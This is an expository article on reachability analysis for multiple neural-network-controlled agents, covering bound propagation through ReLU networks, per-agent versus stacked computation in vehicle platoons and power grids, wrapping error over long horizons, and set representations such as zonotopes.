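# Reachability analysis and assume-guarantee verification for multiple neural-network-controlled agents

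## What it means to verify several neural controllers together

To verify a controller is to prove, by calculation, that the machine it steers can never enter a forbidden state, such as a collision. Engineers have established tools for this when the controller is a set of explicit rules. A neural network has no such rules, only numerical weights set by training, so the only ways to learn what it will do with an input are to run it or to reason about its arithmetic. The problem changes again when several machines, each steered by its own network, move among and respond to one another.

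Typical systems with several neural controllers are platoons of cars that hold a fixed spacing and groups of drones that fly in formation. Each vehicle must take its neighbours into account. The conventional way to do this is to solve an optimisation problem at every control step, which takes more computation than running a small network trained to imitate the solutions. Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023) mention both uses in *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. They also point out that networks can react sharply to small disturbances in their inputs, and that in a group the effect spreads from one controller to the rest of the system.

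### The closed loop and its reachable sets

An *agent* is a vehicle, robot or other device that chooses its own actions. Its *state* is a short list of numbers, such as its position and speed, and the *joint state* lists the states of all agents. Each agent's *policy* is a trained network that maps what the agent observes to its next action, such as an acceleration. In the *closed loop*, the action changes the agent's state, and the new state feeds back into the policy at the next step.

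The *reachable set* at time t contains every state the closed loop can be in at time t from a given set of allowed starting states. If no reachable set up to step T contains a forbidden state, no run can enter one within T steps. T is the *horizon* of the guarantee, so a proof for 50 steps doesn't cover the 51st.

Computing these sets exactly is usually infeasible. Even for linear systems in discrete time, the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Verification methods therefore mostly compute an *over-approximation*, a simpler set (such as a box) that contains the true one but may also include states that never occur. If the over-approximation avoids the forbidden region, the true set does too, but an overlap is inconclusive because the states in it may never occur.

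A method is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe system safe. It is *complete* if it also always reaches an answer and never raises a false alarm. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) surveys methods that are all sound, many of which sacrifice completeness for speed.

A small experiment in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) illustrates how much the extra states in an over-approximation can weaken a guarantee. A network drives a simulated car that is too weak to climb a hill directly and must rock back and forth to gain speed. Julian and Kochenderfer added a bounded disturbance to the engine command and proved that the car always reaches the top for disturbances up to 0.25. In 10,000 simulated runs with the disturbance always opposing the engine, the car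 reached the top whenever the disturbance was below 0.5. Over-approximation accounts for at least part of this gap, and smaller cells might have closed some of it.

Simulation alone, though, cannot prove that a policy is safe, because it tests the policy only at chosen points and the possible inputs are effectively infinite. Julian and Kochenderfer measured what this can miss. They divided the car's states into 341,523 cells and asked which of three actions the network could choose somewhere inside each cell. Sampling 100 random points per cell, about 34 million evaluations, found 344,126 combinations of cell and action in 173 seconds. ReluVal, which bounds the network's output over the whole cell, found 344,127 in 73 seconds. The one missed action may be harmless, but a proof has to include it. Reluplex, an exact solver, took almost 16 hours and reported three further actions, which turned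 out to lie just outside the cell boundaries.

*Falsification* is a stronger kind of testing that deliberately searches for a bad run. It can show that a system is unsafe, but it doesn't prove safety if it finds no bad run.

### Bounding a network over a whole box of inputs

Most verified policies are ReLU networks. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. A verifier needs the range of outputs when the inputs may lie anywhere in a box.

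Interval arithmetic is the method that takes the least computation to bound a neuron's output. For example, suppose a neuron has inputs x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 3, a weighted sum s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1, and an output z = max(s, 0). The sum is smallest when x₁, which has a positive weight, is at its lowest and x₂, which has a negative weight, is at its highest, so s ≥ 0 − 3 + 1 = −2. It is largest when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so s ≤ 2 − 0 + 1 = 3. Therefore z lies between 0 and 3, and the next layer takes that interval as its input.

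For a single neuron this range is exact. It can be too wide when a later layer combines neurons that depend on the same input, because intervals don't record the dependence. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, the function r = max(x + ½, 0) − max(x − ½, 0) rises as a ramp from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its true range is 0 to 1. A network can use such a function to clip a command to the limits of an engine. Interval arithmetic puts the two neurons in [0, 1.5] and [0, 0.5], and subtracting these intervals gives [−0.5, 1.5].

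Linear bounds keep some of the dependence. For the first neuron, three inequalities hold over the whole box:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ 3(s + 2)/5.

Together these constraints enclose the graph of the ReLU in a triangle. At s = 0 the true output is 0 and the triangle allows values up to 1.2, so the relaxation is still loose, but the bounds on z now change with s. For the ramp, the same construction gives a range of −0.125 to 1.125, much closer to the true range. A linear program, which is fast to solve, can then find the worst case over all the triangles at once.

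Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) removes the slack altogether. It adds to each undecided neuron a switch δ that may only be 0 or 1, and replaces the sloping upper bound by two others:

z ≤ s + 2(1 − δ), z ≤ 3δ.

With δ = 1 these force z = s, and with δ = 0 they force z = 0, which are the two branches of the ReLU. The constants 2 and 3 come from the interval step. If they are too small, the program excludes behaviour that the real network has, and the proof is no longer sound. Liu and colleagues note that if δ may take fractional values, the constraints reduce to the triangle again. The exact encoding needs a switch for each undecided neuron, so k undecided neurons can give 2ᵏ patterns to rule out. The problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network.

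Semidefinite programming (SDP) takes another route and reasons with quadratic expressions. The output of a ReLU satisfies z ≥ s and z(z − s) = 0 exactly, and the range of s gives (s + 2)(3 − s) ≥ 0. From these facts one can prove z ≤ 3 through an identity that anyone can check by multiplying out:

3 − z = 0.2(s + 2)(3 − s) + 1.4(z − s) − 0.8z(z − s) + 0.2(s − 2z + 3)².

On the right, the first two terms cannot be negative, the third is zero, and the last is a square, so 3 − z cannot be negative. An SDP solver searches for multipliers like 0.2, 1.4 and 0.8 for all neurons together, to get the tightest bound they can support. Gates and colleagues use this approach, with quadratic constraints for the input box, the ReLUs and the set of next states. In an earlier comparison that they cite, linear programs were faster and SDPs gave tighter bounds.

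When any of these bounds is too loose, one can cut the input box in two and bound each half separately. On the ramp, one cut at x = 0 makes the linear bounds exact on both sides. Larger networks may need many cuts, exponentially many in the worst case.

This analysis covers one evaluation of the network. To analyze the closed loop, a verifier bounds the network's action, propagates the whole set of states through the equations of motion, uses the resulting set as the next input box, and repeats.

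### What a second neural agent changes

A system with two aircraft may contain only one agent that makes decisions. Julian and Kochenderfer also verified a simplified collision-avoidance system in which a network tells a pilot to climb or descend. They assumed that the other aircraft flies level, so the calculation represents it only by a relative altitude and a countdown. The proof covered 3.65 million cells and took 175 processor-hours of network queries. It fails if the pilot may accelerate at up to half the strength of gravity or react three seconds late, because the reachable set then overlaps the collision zone. A late pilot can keep following outdated advice, climbing after the system has switched to "descend" and descending after it has switched to "climb", until the aircraft meet. The proof held again when the system was allowed to reverse its advice at most once.

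If the other aircraft had the same system on board, the state would also have to include that aircraft's climb rate and last advisory. On Julian and Kochenderfer's grid, this would multiply the number of cells by 387 (43 climb-rate intervals times 9 advisories), to about 1.4 billion. Methods without a grid also scale poorly. When Gates and colleagues ran an existing SDP method on the joint state of a platoon, the running time rose from 4 seconds for one vehicle to more than 11 hours for five.

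The forbidden region can also move, since the space another vehicle occupies moves with that vehicle, while a wall stays in place. Defining the region in the joint state, as all combinations in which two positions are too close, makes it fixed, but it then can't be defined for either agent alone. The alternative is to use *relative coordinates*, the position of one agent as seen from the other, and *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (2024) defines its collision set that way.

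The third difficulty, which seems the least visible in a list of dimensions, is that each policy's actions affect the other policies' later inputs. Bounding agent A's action requires a range for agent B's position, which depends on what B did a step earlier, which depended on where A was. Any slack in the bounds for A therefore carries over into the bounds for B, and then into later bounds for A.

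### Who observes whom

Control engineers, including Gates and colleagues, use three standard terms for multi-agent control, based on whose states each agent's action depends on. In *centralised* control, the action depends on the states of all agents. In *distributed* control, it depends on the states of some of the other agents, as in the platoon Gates and colleagues study, where each vehicle receives information only from the one in front. In *decentralised* control, it depends only on the agent's own state.

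Machine learning uses "decentralised" more loosely than control engineering does. In "decentralised execution", each agent acts on its own local observation, which may include a neighbour's position. A control engineer would call a system with such shared information distributed. The distinction between distributed and centralised control matters for proofs because a verifier can often analyse a distributed system one agent and its few neighbours at a time, whereas a centralised policy takes the whole joint state as its input.

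### Two vehicles on a line

A leader starts at position 3 and a follower at position 0 on a straight line. At every step the leader moves forward by a distance d between 0 and 2 units, a range that can be treated as a bound already proved for its network's output. The follower moves forward by the same distance in the same step. A single ReLU neuron can implement the follower's policy, since max(d, 0) = d whenever d is not negative. A gap of zero or less between the two agents counts as a collision.

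After t steps with displacements d₁, …, dₜ, the leader is at 3 + d₁ + … + dₜ and the follower is at d₁ + … + dₜ. The gap is always 3, whatever the displacements, so the system is safe over an unbounded horizon.

A verifier that works with boxes loses the link between the two displacements, which is the only reason the gap holds. After one step, the true reachable set is the line segment from (0, 3) to (2, 5), with the follower's position written first. The smallest box around it lets the follower be anywhere from 0 to 2 and the leader anywhere from 3 to 5, so it contains the point (2, 3), a gap of 1 that never occurs. The box is sound and, after one step, still free of collisions.

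The follower's policy in this example is fixed. One could instead let the follower move any distance between 0 and 2 and ask whether some choice avoids a collision whatever the leader does. Standing still does, but that does not show that a trained follower is safe. A follower trained to always move 2 units crashes into a leader that stops, as the gap goes from 3 to 1 to −1. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the main tool for the case where the follower can choose its moves, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats control as a game against a worst-case opponent.

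### How little of the literature covers more than one agent

Gates and colleagues believed in 2023 that theirs was the first work to address reachability explicitly for several neural-controlled agents. Later surveys suggest that the area is still small. Manganaris and colleagues discuss multi-agent policies only in their closing pages on future work, where they call formal methods for them "far less explored" than for single agents. They point to contracts, in which each agent's guarantee holds as long as the others keep theirs, but add that nobody has yet applied contracts at the scale practical robots need.

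Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, list verifying several agents together as an open challenge. Of the methods in their main comparison, only three analyze several time steps, and the rest check one decision at a time. They propose a definition for cooperative teams, under which a team violates a property if at least one agent, in some situation it can actually reach, violates it by its own action. This lets each agent be checked separately and in parallel, and it fits properties that a single agent can break alone. But the gap between two vehicles depends on what both do, since a follower's move of 2 units is correct if the leader also moves 2 and dangerous if the leader stops. Marzari and colleagues leave open when checking the agents one by one is enough to guarantee the safety of the team.

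## Forward reachable sets, for all agents at once or one agent at a time

To compute the reachable sets of a team, a verifier can start from the set X₀ of allowed starting states and follow all agents forward in time. If F(x) is the joint state one control step after x, these *forward reachable sets* are

R₀ = X₀, Rₖ₊₁ = {F(x) : x in Rₖ}.

The answer holds only for the chosen X₀. Manganaris and colleagues explain that forward sets suit questions about a specific worst-case start, while calculating backward from a forbidden set shows in general which states are safe.

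A verifier can over-approximate these sets in two ways. The *stacked* computation combines the states of all agents into one vector and treats the team as a single system with one large controller. The *per-agent* computation keeps a separate set for each agent and computes its next set from the current sets of that agent and its *neighbours*, the agents whose states affect its motion or policy.

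Induction on the time step shows that the per-agent computation is sound. Each agent's initial set contains its starting state. Suppose that at step k every agent's true state lies in its own set. An agent's next state depends only on its own state and its neighbours' states, and the computation covers every combination of these states within their sets, so the next state lies in the agent's next set. Each agent's bound relies on its neighbours' bounds from one step earlier, and the section on contracts discusses this dependence.

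### Computing one agent's next box

Gates and colleagues worked this out for linear dynamics. In their model, agent i moves according to

xᵢ(k+1) = Aᵢᵢ xᵢ(k) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ(k) + Bᵢ uᵢ(k) + wᵢ(k),

where the sum runs over the neighbours j, uᵢ is the action and wᵢ is a known outside input. The matrices Aᵢⱼ describe how a neighbour's state enters the agent's own equations, apart from any influence through the policy. In a platoon, a vehicle's state consists of its spacing error (the actual distance to the vehicle in front minus the desired one), its speed and its acceleration. The spacing error grows at the rate at which the vehicle in front is faster, so that vehicle's speed appears in the follower's equations.

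Each agent has one small network per neighbour, which takes the agent's state and that neighbour's state as input. The agent adds the outputs and clips the sum to its engine's limits. Gates and colleagues merge the small networks into one. The first layer copies the agent's own state into each of them, the weight matrices become diagonal blocks of larger matrices with zeros elsewhere, and the last layer adds the outputs. The merged network computes the same function, so merging adds no approximation error.

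The clipping becomes two further ReLU layers. For a raw output y and limits l and h,

a = max(y − l, 0), b = max(h − l − a, 0), u = h − b.

With limits −5 and 5, a raw output of 7 gives a = 12, b = 0 and u = 5, while a raw output of 2 gives a = 7, b = 3 and u = 2.

For one step, the verifier puts the states of the agent and its neighbours, the output of every neuron, and the constant 1 into a vector. It describes the input ranges and the ReLUs by the same kind of quadratic constraints as in the single-neuron example. The goal is to prove an inequality for the next state, Hᵀxᵢ(k+1) ≤ c, where the user picks the direction H and the solver looks for the smallest c.

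As before, the solver weights each of these facts with a multiplier (non-negative for an inequality). It then requires that

(input facts) + (ReLU facts) + 2(Hᵀxᵢ(k+1) − c) ≤ 0

for every possible value of the vector, even values the network could never produce. That condition says that a certain matrix is negative semidefinite, which is the type of constraint an SDP handles. For values that the network can produce, the first two groups are at least zero, so the last term cannot be positive and c is a valid bound. Each SDP yields one facet of the new set. A box needs two facets per coordinate, which makes six programs for a vehicle with three state variables.

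The second step of the two-vehicle example is small enough to do by hand. After one step the follower's position p is between 0 and 2. The follower then observes a displacement s between 0 and 2 and moves by z = max(s, 0). Its new position is at most 4, because

4 − (p + z) = ½p(2 − p) + ½(2 − p)² + ½s(2 − s) + 3(z − s) − 2z(z − s) + ½(2 − 2z + s)².

The terms with p(2 − p) and s(2 − s) come from the input box, those with z − s and z(z − s) come from the ReLU, and the rest are squares.

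Gates and colleagues prove that the resulting polytope contains the true set. They also describe it in their theorem as the smallest such polytope, but they do not prove this. How tight it is depends on the directions the user chose and on how much slack the quadratic constraints leave, which can be considerable in a larger network.

The method also allows for uncertain dynamics, where Aᵢᵢ and Bᵢ may each be any weighted average of a finite list of known matrices. The output inequality is linear in these matrices, so one set of multipliers that works for every pair from the two lists also works for all the averages. A list of C matrices for Aᵢᵢ and D for Bᵢ adds C × D constraints to the program. In the platoon, letting both matrices vary by 1% in either direction takes four constraints and gives visibly larger sets. This variation scales each matrix as a whole, so it doesn't cover independent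 errors in separate entries. The effect of the neighbours, Aᵢⱼ, must still be known exactly.

### Nine vehicles and four power areas

In the platoon experiment, each of the nine vehicles had a policy with two hidden layers of 15 neurons. Its inputs were the vehicle's spacing error and its speed and acceleration relative to the vehicle in front. At the start, the spacing errors were within 0.1 of zero and the speeds within 0.05 of 20. The reference speed then dropped by 2, and Gates and colleagues computed boxes for five steps of 0.1 seconds.

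That horizon is short for a platoon of this length. A vehicle's next state depends only on its own state and that of the vehicle in front, so the effect of the lower speed can spread back by at most one vehicle per step and cannot pass the fifth vehicle in five steps. The change has not yet reached the last four vehicles, so their boxes do not show its effect. The boxes also cover only the sampled instants, not the time between them.

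The computing times, for platoons of one to five vehicles, are the main result.

| Vehicles | Per-agent computation (s) | Stacked computation (s) | Stacked ÷ per-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 | 4.01 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7.04 | 75.39 | 11 |
| 3 | 11.60 | 562.94 | 49 |
| 4 | 14.17 | 3,636.62 | 257 |
| 5 | 20.82 | 41,025.05 | 1,970 |

The per-agent method takes roughly 4 seconds for each additional vehicle. It could also process the vehicles in parallel, since the programs for one step don't depend on each other's results.

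The difference comes from the size of the programs. For five vehicles, both methods bound 30 facets per step if both produce boxes. In the per-agent method, the vector for one facet has 39 entries: six states, 30 hidden neurons, two neurons for clipping and the constant. In the stacked method it has 176, because every program contains all five networks. The solver works with square matrices of that size, and its running time rises steeply as they grow.

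The size of each program therefore depends on the agent's number of neighbours and no longer on the size of the team. A tenth vehicle in the platoon would add six programs per step, each the same size as the existing ones. Another neighbour for an existing agent would add one state vector and one network to each of that agent's programs. If every agent reacts to every other, the programs grow with the team again.

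In a second experiment, the agents are four areas of a power grid connected in a chain, so they have different numbers of neighbours. In each area, neural networks adjust the generators to hold the frequency steady after a change in load. Each area's state consists of the deviations of rotor angle, frequency, mechanical power and steam-valve position from their normal values. The networks have two hidden layers of 10 neurons. The two middle areas have two neighbours each, so their vectors have 55 entries, compared with 31 for the areas at the ends. Gates and colleagues computed sets for three steps of one second and plotted simulated runs alongside them.

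Neither experiment included a forbidden region. The results are bounds on where each agent can be, which could then be compared with a safety requirement.

### What separate boxes leave out

If the agents do not influence one another and nothing links their starting states or disturbances, the joint reachable set is exactly the product of the individual sets, so analyzing one agent at a time loses no precision. Otherwise, the product also contains combinations of states that never occur together.

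In the two-vehicle example, the box after one step was free of collisions. After the second step, the separate sets are [0, 4] for the follower and [3, 7] for the leader, which overlap between 3 and 4. The verifier can't rule out that the follower is at 4 while the leader is at 3, although the true gap is always 3. Every bound is exact, since the follower can be at 4 and the leader can be at 3, but not at the same time. Bounding the follower's network more carefully would not help, because the separate sets don't record which positions occur together.

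Gates and colleagues report that their method and the stacked method produced the same bounds. The bounds match because both methods pass a box from one step to the next, and a box over the joint state is already a product of separate intervals. An agent's next position depends only on that agent and its neighbours, so other agents' variables add nothing to the bound on that position. Stacking becomes more accurate only if the verifier also bounds quantities that involve several agents, such as leader minus follower, and keeps those bounds as constraints on the next step's input.

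The platoon model already does part of this, since a vehicle's spacing error is one of its state variables and gets its own bound. But separate intervals still bound the two vehicles' speeds. If two cars always travel at the same speed, somewhere between 19.95 and 20.05, the boxes still allow their speeds to differ by 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the bound on the spacing error at every step.

For linear systems without neural networks, *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues, 2018) avoids feeding split sets back into the calculation. It divides the variables into pairs and does all set operations in two dimensions, but multiplies matrices in full size. It computes each step directly from the starting set using powers of the system matrix, so the error from splitting does not compound as long as the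 inputs stay constant. The paper analyses a system with more than 10,000 variables this way, and notes that some error is unavoidable for general linear systems. The method's matrix powers cannot be used with a ReLU policy, which makes the loop nonlinear. Even for a linear version of the two-vehicle example, the method would lose the information about the gap, because the shared displacement is an input and splitting the inputs separates the leader's displacement from the follower's.

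Adding redundant coordinates is a remedy that works for nonlinear systems. In the example, the verifier can track the gap g as a third variable. If it updates g by interval arithmetic, it gets 3 + [0, 2] − [0, 2] = [1, 5] after one step, which is no improvement. If it bounds the difference d − max(d, 0) in a single calculation, the result is zero and g stays at 3. The extra coordinate therefore helps only when its update is calculated for both agents jointly.

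Gould, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling*, tested redundant coordinates on platoons of 3 to 12 agents that must pass a fixed obstacle. The leader followed a precomputed plan, and each follower used a conventional tracking rule. For every agent and axis, they added a coordinate equal to the sum of position and velocity, and used its bounds to tighten the bounds on the original coordinates. Plain intervals took less than 0.03 seconds to compute but overlapped the obstacle at every platoon size. Tightening the intervals made it possible to prove that all agents avoid the obstacle, in 0.03 seconds for 3 agents and 35 seconds for 12. CORA, a toolbox that represents sets as zonotopes (shapes built by adding line segments, which can record correlations), also succeeded, and took only about 13 seconds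 for 12 agents. Each added coordinate involves only one agent and the obstacle is fixed, so the experiment does not test whether the method can prove that agents avoid one another.

Separate reachable sets can be enough when agents keep well apart. In *Verse* (2026), a verification tool for agents with hand-written decision rules, a scenario with two drones counts as safe because their reachable sets never come too close at the same moment. The sets may cover the same place at different times. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026), eight real quadrotors ran the comparison in flight. Each one computes a box for its next 4 seconds, broadcasts it, and checks it against the boxes it receives. In one example, two boxes overlapped when the computer had 0.001 seconds to compute them but not when it had 0.05 seconds,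 because the extra time allowed smaller time steps, which gave tighter boxes. The boxes come from a simple motion model, and the quadrotors have no neural controllers.

### Both ways round an obstacle

Convexity causes a different failure, which tracking the gap does not fix. A set is *convex* if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Boxes and polytopes are convex, and most of the methods so far produce one such set per step.

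Suppose an agent drives from left to right towards another agent that stands still at the origin, and a collision means coming within 1 unit of it. Runs that start slightly above the x-axis pass above the still agent, and runs that start slightly below the axis pass below it. If at some step one run is at (0, 1.5) and another is at (0, −1.5), every convex set that contains both points also contains (0, 0), the position of the still agent. A verifier that encloses all runs in one convex set at each step therefore has to report a possible collision, even if every run is safe.

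Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett show this with a trained policy in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*. None of their simulated runs enters the stationary agent, but the convex forward sets overlap it. They merged both agents' controllers and solved the optimisation exactly with MILPs, so neither splitting nor loose bounds on the network can explain the overlap. Because the other agent does not move, the relative position also differs from the absolute one only by a constant. (They describe the method of Gates and colleagues as one optimisation over all agents, which fits the stacked baseline better than the per-agent method.) A backward calculation, explained in a later section, proves the same system safe.

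Dong and colleagues conclude that forward methods are poorly suited to agents trained to avoid collisions, especially when the policies are safe. The example supports this for convex sets. One could instead split the starting set along the centre line and follow the two halves separately, or use set representations that need not be convex. Gates and colleagues mention such representations among existing work on single controllers.

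Cutting has a limit, though, because a ReLU policy with linear dynamics is a continuous function. If the starting set is connected, the reachable positions at every later step are connected too. In a safe system, the positions above and below the obstacle must therefore be joined by a strip that goes around it, typically reached by runs that started almost exactly on the centre line and are still in front of the obstacle. The true set is shaped like a horseshoe. Each half of the starting set still includes runs from the dividing line, so its convex set can cut across the obstacle's edge, and the cells near the line may have to be very small.

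### Nonlinear dynamics and graph networks

Gates and colleagues assume linear dynamics, but a car that steers or a drone that tilts has nonlinear dynamics. Recent work on forward sets for nonlinear systems mostly considers one controller. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between bounding the network's action over the current set and enclosing the motion until the next action with Taylor models, which are polynomials plus an error interval. The resulting sets also cover the time between control steps, and the dynamics may themselves be a neural network. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) approximates forward and backward sets for nonlinear systems, also under a specific neural controller.

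*Closing the Loop* (2026) also defines its problem with one network, but lets the unsafe region differ from step to step. The region can therefore represent another vehicle whose movements are known in advance, but not one that reacts to the first agent, because the region would then depend on what that agent does. One could merge all the policies into a single network and apply any of these methods to the joint state, but this is the stacked computation, whose running time grows as the platoon timings show.

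The induction behind the per-agent computation does not require linear dynamics. A nonlinear single-agent method could compute each agent's next set by treating its neighbours' current sets as bounded inputs. Nobody seems to have published this for teams in which every agent has a neural policy. The nearest large example is *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023), which analyses platoons of up to 50 vehicles whose engine limits make the dynamics nonlinear. Only the leader has a neural network, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and the other vehicles use a conventional tracking rule.

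Many policies for robot teams are *graph neural networks*, in which each agent is a node, each pair of agents in contact is an edge, and every layer combines a node's data with its neighbours' data. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) computes the outputs such a network can produce when the node and edge data are uncertain. The combining step is linear, so the method carries sets through it exactly, and only the ReLUs introduce over-approximation. The method was tested on networks that predict the behaviour of power grids with up to 118 connection points.

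This covers only one evaluation of the network on a fixed graph. In a moving team, contacts appear and disappear, so one reachable set may contain several graphs. Edge data would usually be relative positions, which follow from the positions of the two agents. Treating node and edge uncertainty as independent, as Tumlin and colleagues do for power grids, would lose that link, just as using separate boxes for two vehicles loses information about the gap between them.

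The savings from splitting would also shrink with each added layer. In a network with K layers, an agent's action depends on all agents up to K contacts away. On a square grid where each agent is in contact with four others, there are 2K(K + 1) such agents, or 4 for one layer, 12 for two and 24 for three.

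## How error grows with the horizon, and proofs without a time limit

The platoon proof of Gates and colleagues covers half a second of driving. Longer horizons are harder because each step starts from the previous step's over-approximation, whose extra states lead to more extra states. Engineers call this accumulation the *wrapping effect*.

The error can be large even when every single step is as tight as possible. Suppose the state is a point in the plane that rotates 45 degrees around the origin at every step, and the starting set is a square of side 1 centred on the origin. After one step the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it has side 1.41. The second step rotates that box, and the smallest upright box around the result has side 2, although the true set is the original square again. After eight steps the box has side 16, and its area is 256 times that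 of the true set.

Some of the growth is true spread, not error. In the two-vehicle example, the leader can reach every position from 3 to 3 + 2k after k steps, so no method can narrow that interval. To tell error from true spread, Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, divide the size of the computed set by the size of the true set, so that 1 means no error. Nobody can compute the true set for most neural loops, so they replace it with the smallest box around a million samples. Because this compares a box with a box, the ratio leaves out any error that comes from using boxes. In the two-vehicle example, the ratio would be close to 1 at every step, even after the boxes overlap and the proof fails.

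*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) measures the effect by comparing NNV, a tool that passes shapes from step to step, with a method that works on a fixed grid instead. Both computed the states from which a system can enter a forbidden region. NNV's sets were 1.9 to 3.2 times as large, and the ratio grew with the horizon.

### How long the two boxes stay apart

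If the leader moves between a and a + w at each step, then after k steps the follower is between ka and ka + kw, and the leader is between 3 + ka and 3 + ka + kw. These intervals meet once kw reaches 3, which happens at step 2 for w = 2 and at step 15 for w = 0.2. Because a cancels out, only the uncertainty about the leader's movement, w, matters. Halving w roughly doubles the horizon, but the horizon is finite for any positive w.

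The true gap is still 3 in all these cases. By contrast, if a follower copies the leader only approximately and can move up to 0.1 too far at each step, the true gap can shrink by 0.1 per step, and the vehicles can collide at step 30. A tighter verifier cannot help, because the system itself drifts. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still violate safety through compounding errors.

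### Unrolling several steps into one problem

One remedy for wrapping is to place k copies of the policy and the equations of motion in a single optimisation problem and bound the state after k steps directly from the starting set. This is *unrolling*, which the literature calls symbolic reachability. The intermediate states remain variables, so the verifier never encloses them in a box. Unrolling two steps of the rotating system gives a quarter turn, for which the box is exact.

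For the two vehicles, unrolling helps only if the verifier bounds the gap itself, as with the redundant coordinate in the previous section. If it bounds each position separately, it gets the same overlapping intervals as without unrolling.

Solving time can rise quickly as more steps are unrolled together. If one step needs m on/off switches in a MILP, k steps need km, and the solver may have to check about 2ᵏᵐ patterns in the worst case. Verifiers therefore usually unroll in blocks and accept the error from one box at the end of each block. Sidrane and Tumova automate the choice of block length. Starting from the first step, their algorithm tries longer and longer blocks until it estimates that a longer one would exceed the time budget, then uses the length it found for the remaining steps. It reached a similar error to hand-chosen schedules in 20 to 70% less time.

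*Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) presents CARV, a method that tightens reachable sets only when they touch an obstacle, since a loose set does no harm elsewhere. CARV computes the sets in single steps, which take little computation. When a set touches an obstacle, CARV recomputes it by unrolling from an earlier set. The method was tested on a simulated ground robot with three state variables. A network with hidden layers of 40, 20 and 10 neurons steers the robot past two circular obstacles over 52 steps. CARV proved safety in 9.3 seconds. Unrolling the whole horizon ran out of memory, and a fixed schedule of blocks took 9.7 seconds but failed to prove safety.

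### Richer shapes

A set shape that records how variables depend on one another, such as the zonotopes that CORA builds from line segments, loses less at each step. After k steps with displacements between 0 and 2, the two vehicles' positions, follower first, form the zonotope

(k, k + 3) + e₁(1, 1) + … + eₖ(1, 1), with every eᵢ between −1 and 1.

Each eᵢ shifts both vehicles equally, so the gap is 3 for every k. This works because the follower's neuron stays on throughout this range. A neuron that could be either on or off adds a segment for the approximation error, and the list of segments grows with every step. Tools eventually merge segments to save time, which brings back some wrapping.

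*Polynomial zonotopes* also allow products of the eᵢ, so they can be curved. *Hybrid zonotopes* add on/off switches, so one object can describe several separate pieces or a set with a dent in it. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes to represent reachable sets exactly, but the description grows in proportion to the total number of undecided neurons. The paper therefore also gives a version that limits the size by using the triangle relaxation for some neurons.

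In a Taylor model, the polynomial keeps the dependence on the starting values, but the error intervals form a box, which introduces wrapping error. Shrink wrapping absorbs these intervals into the polynomial. According to *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026), this may add error at first but greatly reduces it over long runs, though the added error becomes severe in high dimensions. That paper studies controllers that run an optimisation at each step, and it applies shrink wrapping separately to the physical state and the controller's internal variables. Teams of agents would also face the problem of high dimensions, since every agent adds variables.

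A large reachable set can still be tight enough to prove a property. In *Polyhedral Enclosures*, Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025) compared their MILP-based tool OvertPoly with CORA using polynomial zonotopes. In a car-following problem, CORA's final set had roughly 50 million times the volume of OvertPoly's. CORA still proved that the car kept the required distance, because that property involves only some of the variables. It took 4.8 seconds, compared with 12.3 for OvertPoly. CORA did not prove the required properties on two harder problems.

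### Splitting the starting set

A verifier can also split the starting set, like any other input box. Rober and How also verified their ground robot this way, using 6 × 6 × 18 = 648 pieces. Over 52 steps, this required 33,696 set computations, which took 540 seconds and all 32 GB of the computer's memory.

The number of pieces grows exponentially with dimension. With 4 pieces per state variable, an agent with four variables needs 4⁴ = 256 boxes, and five such agents analysed jointly need 4²⁰, about 1.1 trillion. At the speed of Rober and How's computer, a single time step would take more than 500 years. Analysing each agent separately takes less computation. If the verifier merges each agent's pieces after every step and splits again, an agent with one neighbour needs 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations per step.

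In the two-vehicle example, splitting the starting set does not help, since it is a single point. Each displacement adds new uncertainty, so the verifier would have to split the displacements instead. Cutting the band of width 2 into ten pieces keeps the boxes apart through step 14, but the verifier would then have to follow 10¹⁴ sequences of pieces.

### Fifty steps with one neural controller

Recent tools combine these remedies. A common test is a simple car model with four state variables, which must reach a small goal region within 50 steps of 0.2 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues verified a policy with 500 neurons by unrolling five blocks of ten steps from a very small starting set, 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 wide in angle and speed. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* instead computes 47 steps forward from the start and 3 steps backward from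 the goal or the forbidden region, then compares the two results.

| System | State variables | Steps | Method | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot, two obstacles | 3 | 52 | CARV (Rober and How) | 9.3 |
| Car following another car | 6 | 50 | OvertPoly (Akinwande and colleagues), single steps | 12 |
| Simple car model | 4 | 50 | OvertPoly, blocks of ten | 3,941 |
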